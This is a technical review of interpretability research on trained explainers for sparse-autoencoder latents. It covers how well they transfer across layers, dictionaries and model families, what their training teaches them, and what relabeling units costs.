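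The ratios combine two opposite effects. Translation probably loses some information, but the transferred explainer has a much larger backbone than the native one and was trained on twice as many labeled latents. A ratio of 1 could therefore mean that translation lost nothing, or that a better explainer offset a large loss.

### Why the scores for the 1B model are low

The same 27B explainer agreed with the reference on 52.3% of its own model's latents in the Global Train-Standard set, but on only 18.2% of the 1B model's latents. The map, the latents and the labels could each explain the gap.

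Bad labels are the least likely of the three explanations. Every test latent passed the same quality filter, whichever model it came from. The researchers also checked 50 retained latents by hand and found their labels generally sound. Bad labels would have to be very common to produce disagreement on four out of five latents.

The map alone doesn't explain the low scores either, because the native 1B explainer needs no map and scores about the same. But the two explainers could score low for different reasons. The native one might be too small to describe the latents well, while the 27B one might receive badly translated directions. The 4B results support the idea that translation lowers scores, since the 27B explainer did worse there despite its size.

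The 1B model's latents may also be harder to identify from their directions. Each dictionary has about 262,000 latents, but the vectors have 1,152 dimensions in the 1B model and 5,376 in the 27B model, which gives about 228 and 49 latents per dimension, respectively. With more latents per dimension, an explainer has to distinguish smaller differences between their directions.

Three additional experiments would help to separate these causes:

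| Experiment | What a high score would show | What a low score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Give a text-reading explainer the exemplars of the 1B latents | The labels are sound and the latents are describable from text | The labels or exemplars are at fault |
| Train a 27B explainer on labeled, translated 1B directions | The translated directions contain enough information, but the finished explainer misreads them | The information is missing after translation, or was never in the directions |
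| Translate the 27B model's own directions into the 1B space and back | The maps preserve most of what the explainer needs | At least one of the two maps, or the smaller space, loses it |

The last experiment is useful because the explainer's score on those directions before translation is already known. It is also a harsh test because it involves two maps. A good result would largely rule out the adapter as a source of error, but a bad result wouldn't prove that the single map from 1B to 27B is faulty.

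A nearest-neighbor lookup among the 27B model's training latents would be a good baseline for any of these experiments. Unlike the lookups described earlier, it needs no labels from the new subject. If it did as well as the explainer, the explainer would add nothing to the map.

### Which directions survive a linear map

Work on maps between models suggests which latents are likely to translate badly. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained the maps in both directions jointly, with a penalty that pushed each map to undo the other. They chose the larger model's layer whose activations correlated best with the smaller model's, rather than assuming that layers at equal relative depth correspond.

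They used the maps to move whole SAEs from a smaller model to a larger one. As in the adapter, the decoder directions pass through the matrix without the constant. The transferred SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. Part of the reason is that directions from a model with 1,152 dimensions can only map into a subspace of at most 1,152 dimensions in the larger model, so they can't represent concepts outside that subspace. This limit matters less for an explainer that describes the smaller model's latents, because it doesn't need those concepts.

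The loss on individual latents matters more. Chen and colleagues divided the latents of GPT-2 Small into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but different content, such as changing a list of fruits to a list of animals. They counted a latent as structural if it was active on every version, such as one for the last comma of a list, and as semantic if it responded only to the fruit.

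For each latent, they then measured how closely its estimated effect on next-token predictions in the larger model matched its effect in the smaller one. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, but some semantic latents transferred very well and others badly.

Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior, showed a similar split when moved between models. Vectors that made Gemma 2 2B reply in a particular language also worked in Gemma 2 9B for some languages, but had little effect for others. More common languages tended to transfer better. An adapter for explainers might therefore do well on frequent concepts and fail on specific, rare ones, and its average score would not show the difference.

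The Gemma 3 results only weakly support this. For the 4B model, the ratio was 0.88 on Low-Index Gold, which contains more common concepts, and 0.81 on Global Gold. But Low-Index Gold is small and influenced the choice of adapter. Grouping the test latents by how often they are active and reporting the ratio for each group would be more informative.

### Models from different families

Meng and colleagues tested only Gemma 3 models, which share a developer and tokenizer. Adapters are harder to fit between models with different tokenizers, because if one model splits a word into two tokens and the other into three, their activations don't form obvious pairs.

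*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing only the activations at the last token of each prompt, where both models have processed the whole prompt, however they split it into tokens. The paper fits maps for 42 ordered pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using a dataset with only 1,030 training conversations.

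MATCHA builds each layer of the destination model from a weighted mixture of all the source model's layers, rather than from a single counterpart, and recalculates the weights for every prompt. A learned projection and a small neural network, the same for all layers, then convert the mixture into the destination model's coordinates.

To test the maps, the researchers translated the activations for new prompts and checked how often the closest real activation in the destination model came from the same prompt. The table compares MATCHA with a version that pairs layers at equal relative depth.

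| Direction of the map | Equal relative depth | MATCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Models of similar size | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| Larger to smaller | 75.7% | 84.7% |
| Smaller to larger | 68.6% | 80.8% |

The advantage was greatest for models from different families. Pairs that included Gemma did worse than the others, but all of them crossed families because Gemma 2 2B was the only Gemma model in the study. The study therefore doesn't show how well two Gemma models align.

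Sudakov and colleagues used the maps to transfer steering vectors and probes, but not explainers. A probe for hallucinations in one model also worked on activations translated from another, but with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

MATCHA would be awkward to use with decoder directions. Meng and colleagues' adapter gives each direction $v$ a single translation, $Wv$, because the other terms cancel. In MATCHA, the layer weights depend on the prompt and the final network is nonlinear, so the effect of adding $v$ varies between texts. Researchers could average the effect over many texts, but the average might not be useful for a latent whose effect differs in each context. MATCHA's success still suggests the simpler improvement of fitting several affine adapters from neighboring source layers and testing which one gives the best descriptions.

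### A finished explainer with a new adapter

One study, *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, has moved a finished explainer to a different model family, but for whole activations rather than SAE latents. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to explain one subject, froze it, and then trained a new adapter from scratch for another subject. They call this adapter-only transfer.

The tokenizers don't have to match, because the first stage of adapter training relies on reproducing text and never compares activations token by token. The questions and answers used later are about the text, not any model's internals, so researchers can reuse them for every subject model. Labels for SAE latents can't be reused this way, because each label belongs to one dictionary.

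All four explainers below have Qwen3-4B as their backbone. The scores are again ROUGE-L.

| Subject | Explainer fine-tuned on | Fact retrieval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.265 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 0.240 | 0.257 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 0.233 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.239 | 0.260 |

Moving the explainer from Qwen to Llama reduced performance slightly, and moving it from Llama to Qwen caused no measurable loss. With the best untrained method as the floor, retained performance on Llama was 0.92 overall and 0.90 for fact retrieval. The fact retrieval figure is more informative because that task requires information from the activation. When the researchers removed the adapter's output, the fine-tuned explainer still classified fairly well from the questions alone but was much weaker at retrieving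 facts.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the frozen explainer. The adapter has about 241 million trainable weights, while the frozen fine-tuning has about 132 million. An adapter that large can do much of the interpretation itself and give the explainer something close to ordinary text. Meng and colleagues' adapter can only apply one fixed matrix, so most of the interpretation has to happen in the explainer.

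A large nonlinear adapter also can't be expected to work on decoder directions, because it learned from complete activations and its constants don't cancel as $b$ does in an affine map. It would need training on latents or on differences between activations.

No published test has moved an explainer for SAE latents to another model family, but the affine adapter would need only a small change to do this. Researchers could run the same text through both models and keep only the positions where a token ends at the same character under both tokenizers, which is common at the ends of words. They could then translate labeled latents of Llama-3.1-8B for the 27B Gemma explainer and use the same scores to compare its descriptions of those latents with the descriptions from the Llama explainer that Li and colleagues trained.

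## What transfer failures show about what explainers learn

Two explainers with the same score on the subject model they were trained on may fail in different cases when applied to another, depending on what they learned in training. There are four plausible accounts of what explainers learn, and each implies different transfer results.

| Account | What training adds | Transfer should work for | Transfer should fail for |
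|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | A memory of labeled directions | Directions close to training directions | Directions far from all of them |
| Self-reading | A way to use the backbone's existing ability to interpret its own activations | Vectors that the backbone's layers can already process | Vectors in another model's coordinates |
| Text reconstruction | Skill at recovering the text behind an activation and answering from it | Any subject whose activations preserve the text | Facts that the subject knows but the text doesn't reveal |
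| Label style | The wording and typical content of the training labels | Scores based on similar labels | Scores based on the unit's activations |

For decoder directions, the evidence favors self-reading as the main account, with smaller contributions from lookup and label style. Text reconstruction matters mainly for explainers of whole activations, because a decoder direction doesn't come from any particular text.

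### Lookup and the room to memorize

The nearest-neighbor test on Llama's latents suggests that a lookup could account for much of a trained explainer's score, but not all of it. The simplest kind of lookup also doesn't easily explain the joint injections by Meng and colleagues, because it would usually copy a label that mentions only one of the two concepts. Besides "love of coffee", the explainer produced "morning coffee" when the coffee direction was injected with a direction for morning, and "coffee and its aroma" when it was injected with one for scents.

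An explainer that stored labels and blended them could also handle two directions at once. In some cases the result is little more than the two labels side by side, such as "assessment and symptom". Where the explainer expressed a relation between the concepts, that relation may have come from the backbone, since any language model can produce a plausible link between "love" and "coffee". The examples show that the explainer can use two directions together, but not how it interprets each one.

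Sign reversal is harder to explain by lookup. The explainer described two latents as "recent events and time" and "recent events", and described both as "dates and years" after their directions were reversed, although the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.178. For a reversed direction $-v$, a lookup based on the dot product would have chosen the training direction least aligned with $v$, whose label would usually be about something else. A lookup that ignored the sign would have returned the original label.

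Meng and colleagues selected these examples too. In another of their pairs, the descriptions changed to "to do" and "how to do something", which are so vague that the explainer might write them for many unfamiliar vectors. Two latents could therefore share a reversed description by coincidence. Researchers could check this by reversing every test latent and measuring whether each new description is closer to that latent's original description than to those of other latents.

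A more informative approach is to vary how much an explainer can memorize. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model frozen and trained only a small map from a unit's vector $h$ to the vector they inserted in place of a token's embedding. They compared several maps, including

$$f(h)=\alpha h+b,\qquad f(h)=\alpha h+UV^{\top}h+b,\qquad f(h)=Wh+b$$

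The first map has one scale $\alpha$ and one bias vector $b$, for a total of 4,097 parameters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It treats all directions alike, so it cannot store a label for any of them. The second map adds a low-rank matrix, which can change a limited number of directions. The third has a full matrix with 16.8 million parameters and can change every direction differently.

On SAE latents, the full matrix memorized its training examples. Its loss fell to 0.64 on the training latents but only to 1.743 on held-out ones, and Pepper and colleagues compare it to a lookup table. The scale-and-bias map had almost the same loss on both sets.

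The researchers also tested how well the maps transferred between sets of vectors. One set came from a dictionary that the company Goodfire trained on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and another from the Llama Scope dictionaries for the base version. A third contained vectors for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, each computed by subtracting the average activation from the activation for a request such as "Tell me about bananas". The table shows hit rates. To measure these, the researchers had texts written from each description and calculated the percentage of texts that activated the latent at all. Each method got six candidate descriptions per latent, and the researchers kept the best and scored it again on new texts.

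| Map trained on | Type of map | Llama Scope latents | Goodfire latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope latents | Scale and bias | 46.1 | 52.1 |
| | With low-rank matrix | 44.6 | 42.1 |
| Goodfire latents | Scale and bias | 47.6 | 59.2 |
| | With low-rank matrix | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| Wikipedia topics | Scale and bias | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| | Full matrix | 22.1 | 32.0 |
| Nothing (untrained) | – | 30.1 | 36.4 |

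Unlike the test on Gemma's two dictionaries, this one includes native scores, so retained performance can be calculated. When transferred from Llama Scope to Goodfire latents, the scale-and-bias map retained 0.69 of the native gain over the untrained method, and the map with the low-rank matrix retained 0.30. In the other direction, the values were 1.09 and 0.93, perhaps because the Goodfire labels are better training data, as Pepper and colleagues suggest.

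The Wikipedia maps differ even more. The full matrix was the best map for the topics, and its descriptions identified the right one among all 50,000 in 93.7% of cases, compared with 79.4% for the scale-and-bias map. But on SAE latents, the full matrix did worse than no training, while the scale-and-bias map still helped.

Explainers with enough capacity can evidently learn something like a lookup table, which makes them transfer worse. A fully fine-tuned explainer has billions of trainable weights, so its success on unseen latents from the training dictionary could depend partly on memorization. This is especially possible for Gemma 2 9B, where He and colleagues used 15,000 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents (92%) for training. An unseen test latent could therefore have close neighbors in the training set.

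### Self-reading in the backbone

The scale-and-bias map is also the best evidence for self-reading. Because it treats all directions alike, the frozen model itself must distinguish a coffee direction from a river direction. This small map still raised the hit rate on Goodfire latents from 36.4% to 59.2%, a gain of 22.8 points. When Pepper and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model's own weights, using LoRA at a low rank of 4, the hit rate was 62.3%, a gain of 25.9 points, though heavier fine-tuning might add more.

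In this account, training mostly makes an existing ability usable, so a few labels should be enough. Meng and colleagues found roughly this pattern. After training on 1,500 labeled latents, about 0.6% of the dictionary, Gemma 3 27B agreed with the reference label for 36.4% of latents in their main test set. That is 70% of the score it reached with 48,000 labels, though part of this early gain must come from learning the label format.

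The ability should also improve with the backbone. Pepper and colleagues trained maps for Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on the Wikipedia topics. Larger models also know more about the topics, so the researchers gave each model the topic names, had it describe each topic without naming it, and scored the descriptions the same way. Scores for reading the vectors rose faster with size than scores for these descriptions, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the improvement.

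The maps trained by Pepper and colleagues didn't need information about layers either. A single scale-and-bias map trained on latents from all 32 layers of Llama had a hit rate of 65.7%, compared with 64.7% for 32 separate maps. (The scoring procedure was more generous here, so these values are not comparable with those in the table.) Similarly, the all-layer explainer of Li, Guo and colleagues changed its descriptions little when the layer number was wrong. If the backbone can interpret directions from many layers in the same way, training on each layer separately adds little.

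Self-reading also predicts that transfer should fail when a backbone receives vectors that its layers didn't learn to process. This fits the Qwen explainer's collapse on Llama's full activations and the difficulty Li, Guo and colleagues had with vectors from components outside the residual stream.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) observed another large drop in accuracy when the explainer and the subject model came from different families. They fine-tuned explainers to answer questions, such as which currency a country uses, from the activations of a whole text. An explainer built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 41% to 84% of the questions correctly from Llama's activations, depending on the category. An explainer built on Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct answered at most 20% correctly in any category, although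 it had also been trained on Llama's activations. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the Ministral explainer received activations only from layer 15, while the Llama explainer's scores are averages over layers 1 to 15. However, the Llama explainer did almost as well on layer 15 alone, so the choice of layer can't explain the gap.

In self-reading, an explainer may write labels by redirecting the processing that its later layers already use to predict text, which wouldn't require self-knowledge in any strong sense. The ability to put an interpretation into words probably matters too, which would help explain why the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B succeeded on the base model's latents.

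### Text reconstruction from whole activations

An activation contains much of the text that led to it. An explainer that can recover that text can answer many questions from the text alone, without interpreting what the subject model computed. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion and consider it a major obstacle to evaluating activation oracles.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether common benchmarks can detect the difference. They gave an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the original text and the question, but no activations. It averaged 64% across six categories of facts, the same as the explainer that read the activations. With Ministral as both subject and explainer, the text-only model did better, at 68% against 61%.

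They then trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations. An ordinary Llama that answered from these imperfect reconstructions again averaged 64%. This shows that text reconstruction would be enough to match the explainer's score, but not that the explainer worked this way.

Their next experiment separates the subject's knowledge from the explainer's. They created three versions of PersonaQA, the dataset of fictional people that Karvonen and colleagues later used for their oracles. In the original, a person's attributes fit the associations of their name, so a reader could guess some of them. In the second, they shuffled the attributes, and in the third, they invented both the people and the attributes. They fine-tuned a subject model on each version but did not fine-tune the explainer on any of them.

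| Version of PersonaQA | Explainer reading activations | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled attributes | 3.5% | 1% |
| Invented people and attributes | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the six attributes, the explainer did well only when the answer could be guessed from the name. When the subject model had learned shuffled attributes, the explainer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was probably relying on its own associations.

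The reverse experiment gave a similar result. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues taught the invented facts to the explainer and used a subject that had never learned them. An explainer that reported only the subject's knowledge should have scored zero, but this one averaged 27%. Some correct answers were probably guesses, because this version of the dataset had at most ten possible answers per attribute. But the average was no higher, at 24%, when both models had learned the facts, so the explainer apparently gained nothing from the subject's knowledge.

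The explainer's failure may be partly due to the activations. In the experiment where both models knew the facts, the linear probes mentioned earlier scored only 25%, about the same as the explainer.

Other results show that explainers sometimes report information that the text doesn't contain. The strongest evidence comes from the Taboo test, where the secret word isn't in the prompt. In Bauer and colleagues' version, an oracle named the word correctly 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of its ten answers agreed, 94.3% were correct, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles provide weaker evidence, with low but above-baseline scores on PersonaQA.

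Pepper and colleagues looked in Llama's activations for information that is missing from both the prompt and the answer. For example, Llama completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. They inserted activations from such prompts into the frozen model through a scale-and-bias map trained on the Wikipedia topics. The unstated name, such as Plato, appeared in at least one description for 91.0% of 500 prompts, compared with 56.4% without training.

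The test was generous because it used 6,400 descriptions per prompt, ten at each of 20 token positions in all 32 layers. Even among prompts where both methods succeeded, the trained map produced the name in only 4.26% of descriptions. The explainer could also have recovered "The Republic" from the activation and supplied "Plato" from its own knowledge. Linear probes found the intermediate name for 85.6% of prompts, which suggests that the activations represent it, but this doesn't show whether the explainer read the name from the activation or supplied it from its own knowledge.

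Bauer and colleagues tried to design training questions that the oracle can't answer by reconstructing the text. They had a language model split the subject's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question was supposed to be hard to answer from the first part's text but answerable from its activations. Replacing an older question dataset with this one raised the oracle's score on their set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310.

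One of those tests checks whether the oracle's answers change when it receives activations for the same tokens in different contexts. An oracle that recovers only the tokens at those positions would fail. But an oracle could still pass by reconstructing the earlier context, since attention carries information about it to those positions.

Comparisons with text-only models give mixed results. On a test of explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning, an oracle that read the last 50 activations scored 2.10 out of 5, better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. The oracle scored 1.26 when it read only the final activation. A fairer comparison would train the text-only model on the same questions. Bauer and colleagues tried this once and found that the model performed about as well as the oracle, but they don't consider the result reliable. They also point out that even if a text-only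 model answered equally well, an oracle would still be useful for establishing whether a particular activation contains some information.

Oracles can also fail to report a concept that a linear probe finds. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly outperformed them.

The explainer in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* may have transferred so well between Qwen and Llama because it reconstructs text. Both stages of its training concerned the text behind an activation. If both models' activations preserve that text, an explainer that works from a reconstruction needs little knowledge of either model's internal concepts. Such transfer is weak evidence about whether the explainer could describe a new subject model's SAE latents.

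Training on latents has a different weakness. When Pepper and colleagues ran the same test of intermediate names on a map trained on SAE latents, it succeeded for only 66.4% of prompts and often just named the current token. Many latents respond to particular tokens, so training had rewarded this kind of description.

### The style and content of the labels

In Pepper and colleagues' experiments, adding the bias vector $b$ produced about 85% of the improvement in loss over the untrained method. The bias is the same for every unit, so it can't contain information about any particular one. When they gave a trained map a zero vector, the model wrote generic descriptions typical of the training labels. When they wrote all the training labels in capital letters, the model wrote accurate descriptions in capitals.

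This is strong evidence that training teaches style, but the 85% overstates how much style matters for accuracy. The loss measures how well the model predicts the label's exact words, including standard openings that contain no information about the unit. The bias may also help the frozen model interpret the vector, for example by steering it toward naming a concept. The higher hit rates support this, because hit rate doesn't directly reward a description for sounding like a label.

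Explainers' descriptions can be more accurate than the labels they were trained on, which suggests that explainers learn more than style. For Llama 3.3 70B, Pepper and colleagues obtained a hit rate of 69.7% with a trained map, against 50.0% for the labels and 60.4% when they could choose among each label and five paraphrases. Fifty-one latents shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". For one of these latents, texts written from the label had a hit rate of 2%, compared with 100% for the trained map's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code".

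Pepper and colleagues compare this to regression, where a fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points used to fit it. For Gemma 2 9B, however, the best map did no better than the labels with paraphrases (38.9% against 39.1%).

*SAEExplainer* tries to overcome the limits of imitation by rewarding descriptions that activate the latent. After ordinary training on Neuronpedia labels, He and colleagues add a stage of preference training:

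1. The explainer writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand new latents.
2. A language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of them produces.
3. The candidate with the highest score becomes the preferred description.
4. The rejected description is the best candidate whose score is at least 15% lower. It is often plausible, which makes the comparison more instructive than one with an obviously bad description.
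5. Training makes the preferred description more likely relative to the rejected one.

They then repeat the process with candidates from the improved explainer, usually for the same latents. No labels are necessary in this stage.

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the resulting explainer had a generative accuracy of 46.1%, compared with 21.0% for the default Neuronpedia labels. This measure is stricter than the hit rate because a text counted as a success only if it produced more than half of the latent's highest recorded activation. A baseline activation oracle scored 20.3%, almost the same as the labels. If the oracle had learned only to imitate the labels, this similarity would be good evidence that imitation reproduces their mistakes.

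But He and colleagues don't report how they trained the oracle. If its training data contained no SAE latents, the 20.3% measures transfer from whole activations to latents instead.

The comparison of training stages by He and colleagues is more informative. On layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the explainer trained only on labels scored lowest on every measure. They report that the first round of preference training increased generative accuracy by 26%, the input score by 20.3 points and the output score by 5 points. The second round brought smaller gains. One latent's description changed from naval ships in general to the commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and its generative accuracy rose from 0 to 100%.

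People also found the descriptions from *SAEExplainer* more useful. Three annotators read a description and two similar texts, then chose the text that activated the latent. Guessing would give 25 correct answers out of 50 latents. The annotators averaged 43.7 with *SAEExplainer*, 31.7 with the activation oracle and 31.0 with the default labels.

The reward also biases the descriptions an explainer learns to write. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy kept rising but the output score fell. Choosing the candidate with the strongest activation seems to favor narrow descriptions of what triggers a latent, at the expense of its wider meaning. An explainer trained this way may transfer well on generative accuracy but less well on tests of a unit's effects.

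An explainer that learns the typical content of labels is also more likely to reuse the same description for many units. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision and estimates that the average label provides only 70% of the information needed to identify its latent. Identifying one latent in a dictionary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so a label with 70% of them would be missing about 5 bits, and roughly 34 latents would fit it equally well. Detection scores don't reveal the problem because they measure how well a description predicts one latent's activity, not whether it fits other latents too.

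He et al. made a similar measurement in their comparison of unrelated latents, using 2,000 latents of Llama-3.1-8B. Among the 10% of pairs with the least similar decoder directions, they calculated the share whose descriptions were among the most similar 10%. If descriptions were unrelated to directions, this share would be about 10%. It was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7% for *SAEExplainer*.

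Collisions, where different latents get nearly the same description, could hide a failed transfer. For example, the default labels for two different latents both begin "Technical terms related to", one for web development and the other for databases. An explainer that became less certain on a new layer or subject model might fall back on such phrases, and a lenient judge could still count many of them as matches. Researchers could detect this by comparing how many latents share nearly the same description with another latent before and after the transfer. McCann's proposed discrimination score would test for it more directly because it penalizes descriptions that fail to distinguish a latent from its neighbors.

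## When an explainer must be retrained, and what it costs

Researchers with a new dictionary, layer or subject model can reuse an existing explainer unchanged, put an adapter in front of it, train on a small set of new labels, or do without a trained explainer and describe every unit from its exemplars.

| Option | What it needs | What published tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse unchanged | The new units' directions, in the explainer's own activation space | Unseen latents, and another dictionary on the same layer |
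| Adapter | Ordinary text, paired activations from both models and, in the only test on latents, a shared tokenizer | Latents of smaller models from the same family |
| Small labeled set | About 1,000 to 1,500 usable labels per layer, and compute for fine-tuning | Unseen latents of the labeled dictionary |
| Relabeling from exemplars | A text corpus, a run of the subject model over it, and a describing model | Neurons, SAE latents and transcoder features |

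Relabeling is the only approach with a track record on every type of unit. Reusing an explainer for single units is still experimental for transcoder features, distant layers and models from another family.

### How many labels training takes

Meng and colleagues give the most detailed results on how the amount of training data affects an explainer. They trained Gemma 3 27B on increasingly large sets of labeled latents from layer 16. The table shows reference agreement on their three test sets.

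| Training labels | Global Train-Standard | Low-Index Gold | Global Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 74.0% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 | 38.4% | 76.0% | 40.7% |
| 6,000 | 41.8% | 76.0% | 44.2% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 80.5% | 49.2% |
| 24,000 | 51.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% | 56.1% |

On the first test set, the first 1,500 labels added 34.8 points, the next 10,500 added 11.7 and the last 36,000 added only 4.2. A small set of labels is nearly enough for the common concepts in Low-Index Gold. For latents from the whole dictionary, more labels continue to help, and agreement on Global Gold rose by 5.5 points the last time the number of labels doubled.

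The curve may understate how well small sets of labels work. Meng and colleagues trained on each set for a single pass, in batches of four, so the explainer with 1,500 labels got 375 updates and the one with 48,000 got 12,000. More passes over a small set might reduce the difference, though they could also lead the explainer to memorize the set. The explainers on the curve also started from the ordinary Gemma model. An explainer already trained on another layer or dictionary might need fewer labels, but neither Meng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this.

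In the hand check of layer 31, only 11.5% of latents had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label, so getting 1,500 usable labels would require describing about 13,000 latents. If the describing model labeled every coherent latent accurately, about 6,700 would be enough. Layer 16 had a higher yield, since its training and test sets together contain over 50,000 latents that passed the automatic filter, at least 19% of the dictionary.

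### The price of a mismatched backbone

Li and colleagues trained explainers for Llama-3.1-8B on sets of different sizes, the smallest with 0.8% of the available latents. This is 1,024 per layer, or almost 32,000 in total. They report what share of its final score each method reached with that set. Multiplying these shares by the final scores gives approximate values:

| Method | Judge similarity, 0.8% of labels | Judge similarity, all labels | Simulator score, 0.8% of labels | Simulator score, all labels |
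|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54 (71%) | 76.2 | 36 (80%) | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 (35%) | 70.3 | 10 (24%) | 40.6 |
| Nearest neighbor | 32 (55%) | 58.5 | 19 (56%) | 33.7 |

With all the labels, Qwen is 6 points behind Llama on judge similarity. With the small set, it is almost 30 points behind and scores below the nearest-neighbor lookup. A mismatched backbone therefore mainly increases the number of labels needed, because Qwen has to learn Llama's coordinates from the same labels that teach it to write descriptions.

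Unlabeled text might replace many of the labels needed for retraining. A projection pretrained on paired activations helped the 70B explainer considerably, but Li and colleagues tested it only with the full set of labels. Testing a pretrained projection for Qwen with different amounts of labeled data would show how far it reduces the number of labels needed.

Llama's own shares overstate the effect of training, because they include what the model could do before it. Measured from the untrained Llama's scores (40.1 and 36.4), training on the small set produced about 39% of the full gain in judge similarity and none of the gain in simulator score. The true gain in simulator score is probably above zero, because the untrained scores are the best of five attempts.

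Pepper and colleagues train a scale-and-bias map and leave the language model frozen, which takes less compute. Some search over scales is still needed. They calibrate a range of scales once for each combination of map and dataset, then generate six descriptions per vector at different scales. Moving such a map to a new dictionary may therefore require a new calibration.

### What relabeling costs

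The neuron database of Choi and colleagues, the best-documented large labeling project, cost about $0.046 per neuron in 2024. For all 458,752 neurons, they paid $15,951 for the describing model, which processed 50.8 billion input tokens and generated 595 million output tokens. Scoring the candidate descriptions with the simulator took 2,891 GPU hours and cost another $5,174. The total does not include running Llama over the corpus to find the exemplars.

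That price covers 50 candidate descriptions per neuron, 25 for its positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, so each candidate cost about $0.0007 before scoring. SAE latents have activations of only one sign, so they would cost about half as much.

Later figures vary widely. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes latents in a structured pattern language, calculates the cost of one description as

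$$\text{cost} = P_{\text{in}}\,(T_{\text{prompt}} + T_{\text{feature}}) + P_{\text{out}}\,T_{\text{out}}$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of an input and an output token, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is the length of the instructions, $T_{\text{feature}}$ the length of the exemplars and $T_{\text{out}}$ the length of the answer. For a GPT-2 dictionary of about 25,000 latents, three methods cost between $54 and $68 with GPT-4o-mini. The structured method alone would cost $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o. At the prices *Semantic Regexes* used for GPT-4o-mini, the tokens of Choi and colleagues would have cost half of what they paid, probably because their fine-tuned version was more expensive.

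Checking descriptions can cost more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents with GPT-4.1, including $45 on scoring. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 for describing a million latents with Llama 3.1 70B, but $6,760 for a fuzzing test of the same number with 100 excerpts each. The $200 looks low, because the exemplars alone would cost about $440 at the token price implied by their scoring costs.

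The most recent cost figure, from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), is for a more thorough method in which an agent writes a hypothesis, tests it on new text and revises it four times. With GPT-4o-mini, each latent took 13 model calls and cost $0.006, 34 times as much as a single description. The projected cost with frontier models was under $0.13 per latent.

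The table applies these prices to 65,000 latents.

| Source of the price | Work per unit | Cost per unit | Cost for 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | One description | $0.0002 | $13 |
| *Semantic Regexes* | One description, GPT-4o-mini | $0.0022–0.0027 | $140–180 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | Four rounds of revision, GPT-4o-mini | $0.006 | $390 |
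| Choi and colleagues | 50 candidates and their scores | $0.046 | $3,000 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | One description and its scores, GPT-4.1 | $0.093 | $6,000 |

The most expensive option in the table costs over 400 times as much as the cheapest. Most of the difference comes from the choice of model and the amount of checking, so comparing relabeling with a trained explainer means little without specifying which kind of relabeling.

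### A new dictionary of 65,000 latents

If the new SAE is on layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, which already has an explainer, that explainer can take the new decoder directions unchanged. The test on Gemma's second dictionary suggests that this works. Each description requires a prompt of a few dozen tokens and an answer of at most 15. Training a new explainer would make little sense unless a check reveals a problem.

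However, reuse may save little money. Writing one description per latent from exemplars costs between $13 and $180 in total, plus a run of the subject model over some text. Checking a reused explainer also requires such a run, which costs about the same whether it collects exemplars for 300 latents or 65,000. Reuse is more attractive when there are many dictionaries to describe, when the alternative is the $3,000 method, or when the explainer writes better descriptions than a general-purpose model, as *SAEExplainer* did on its own dictionaries.

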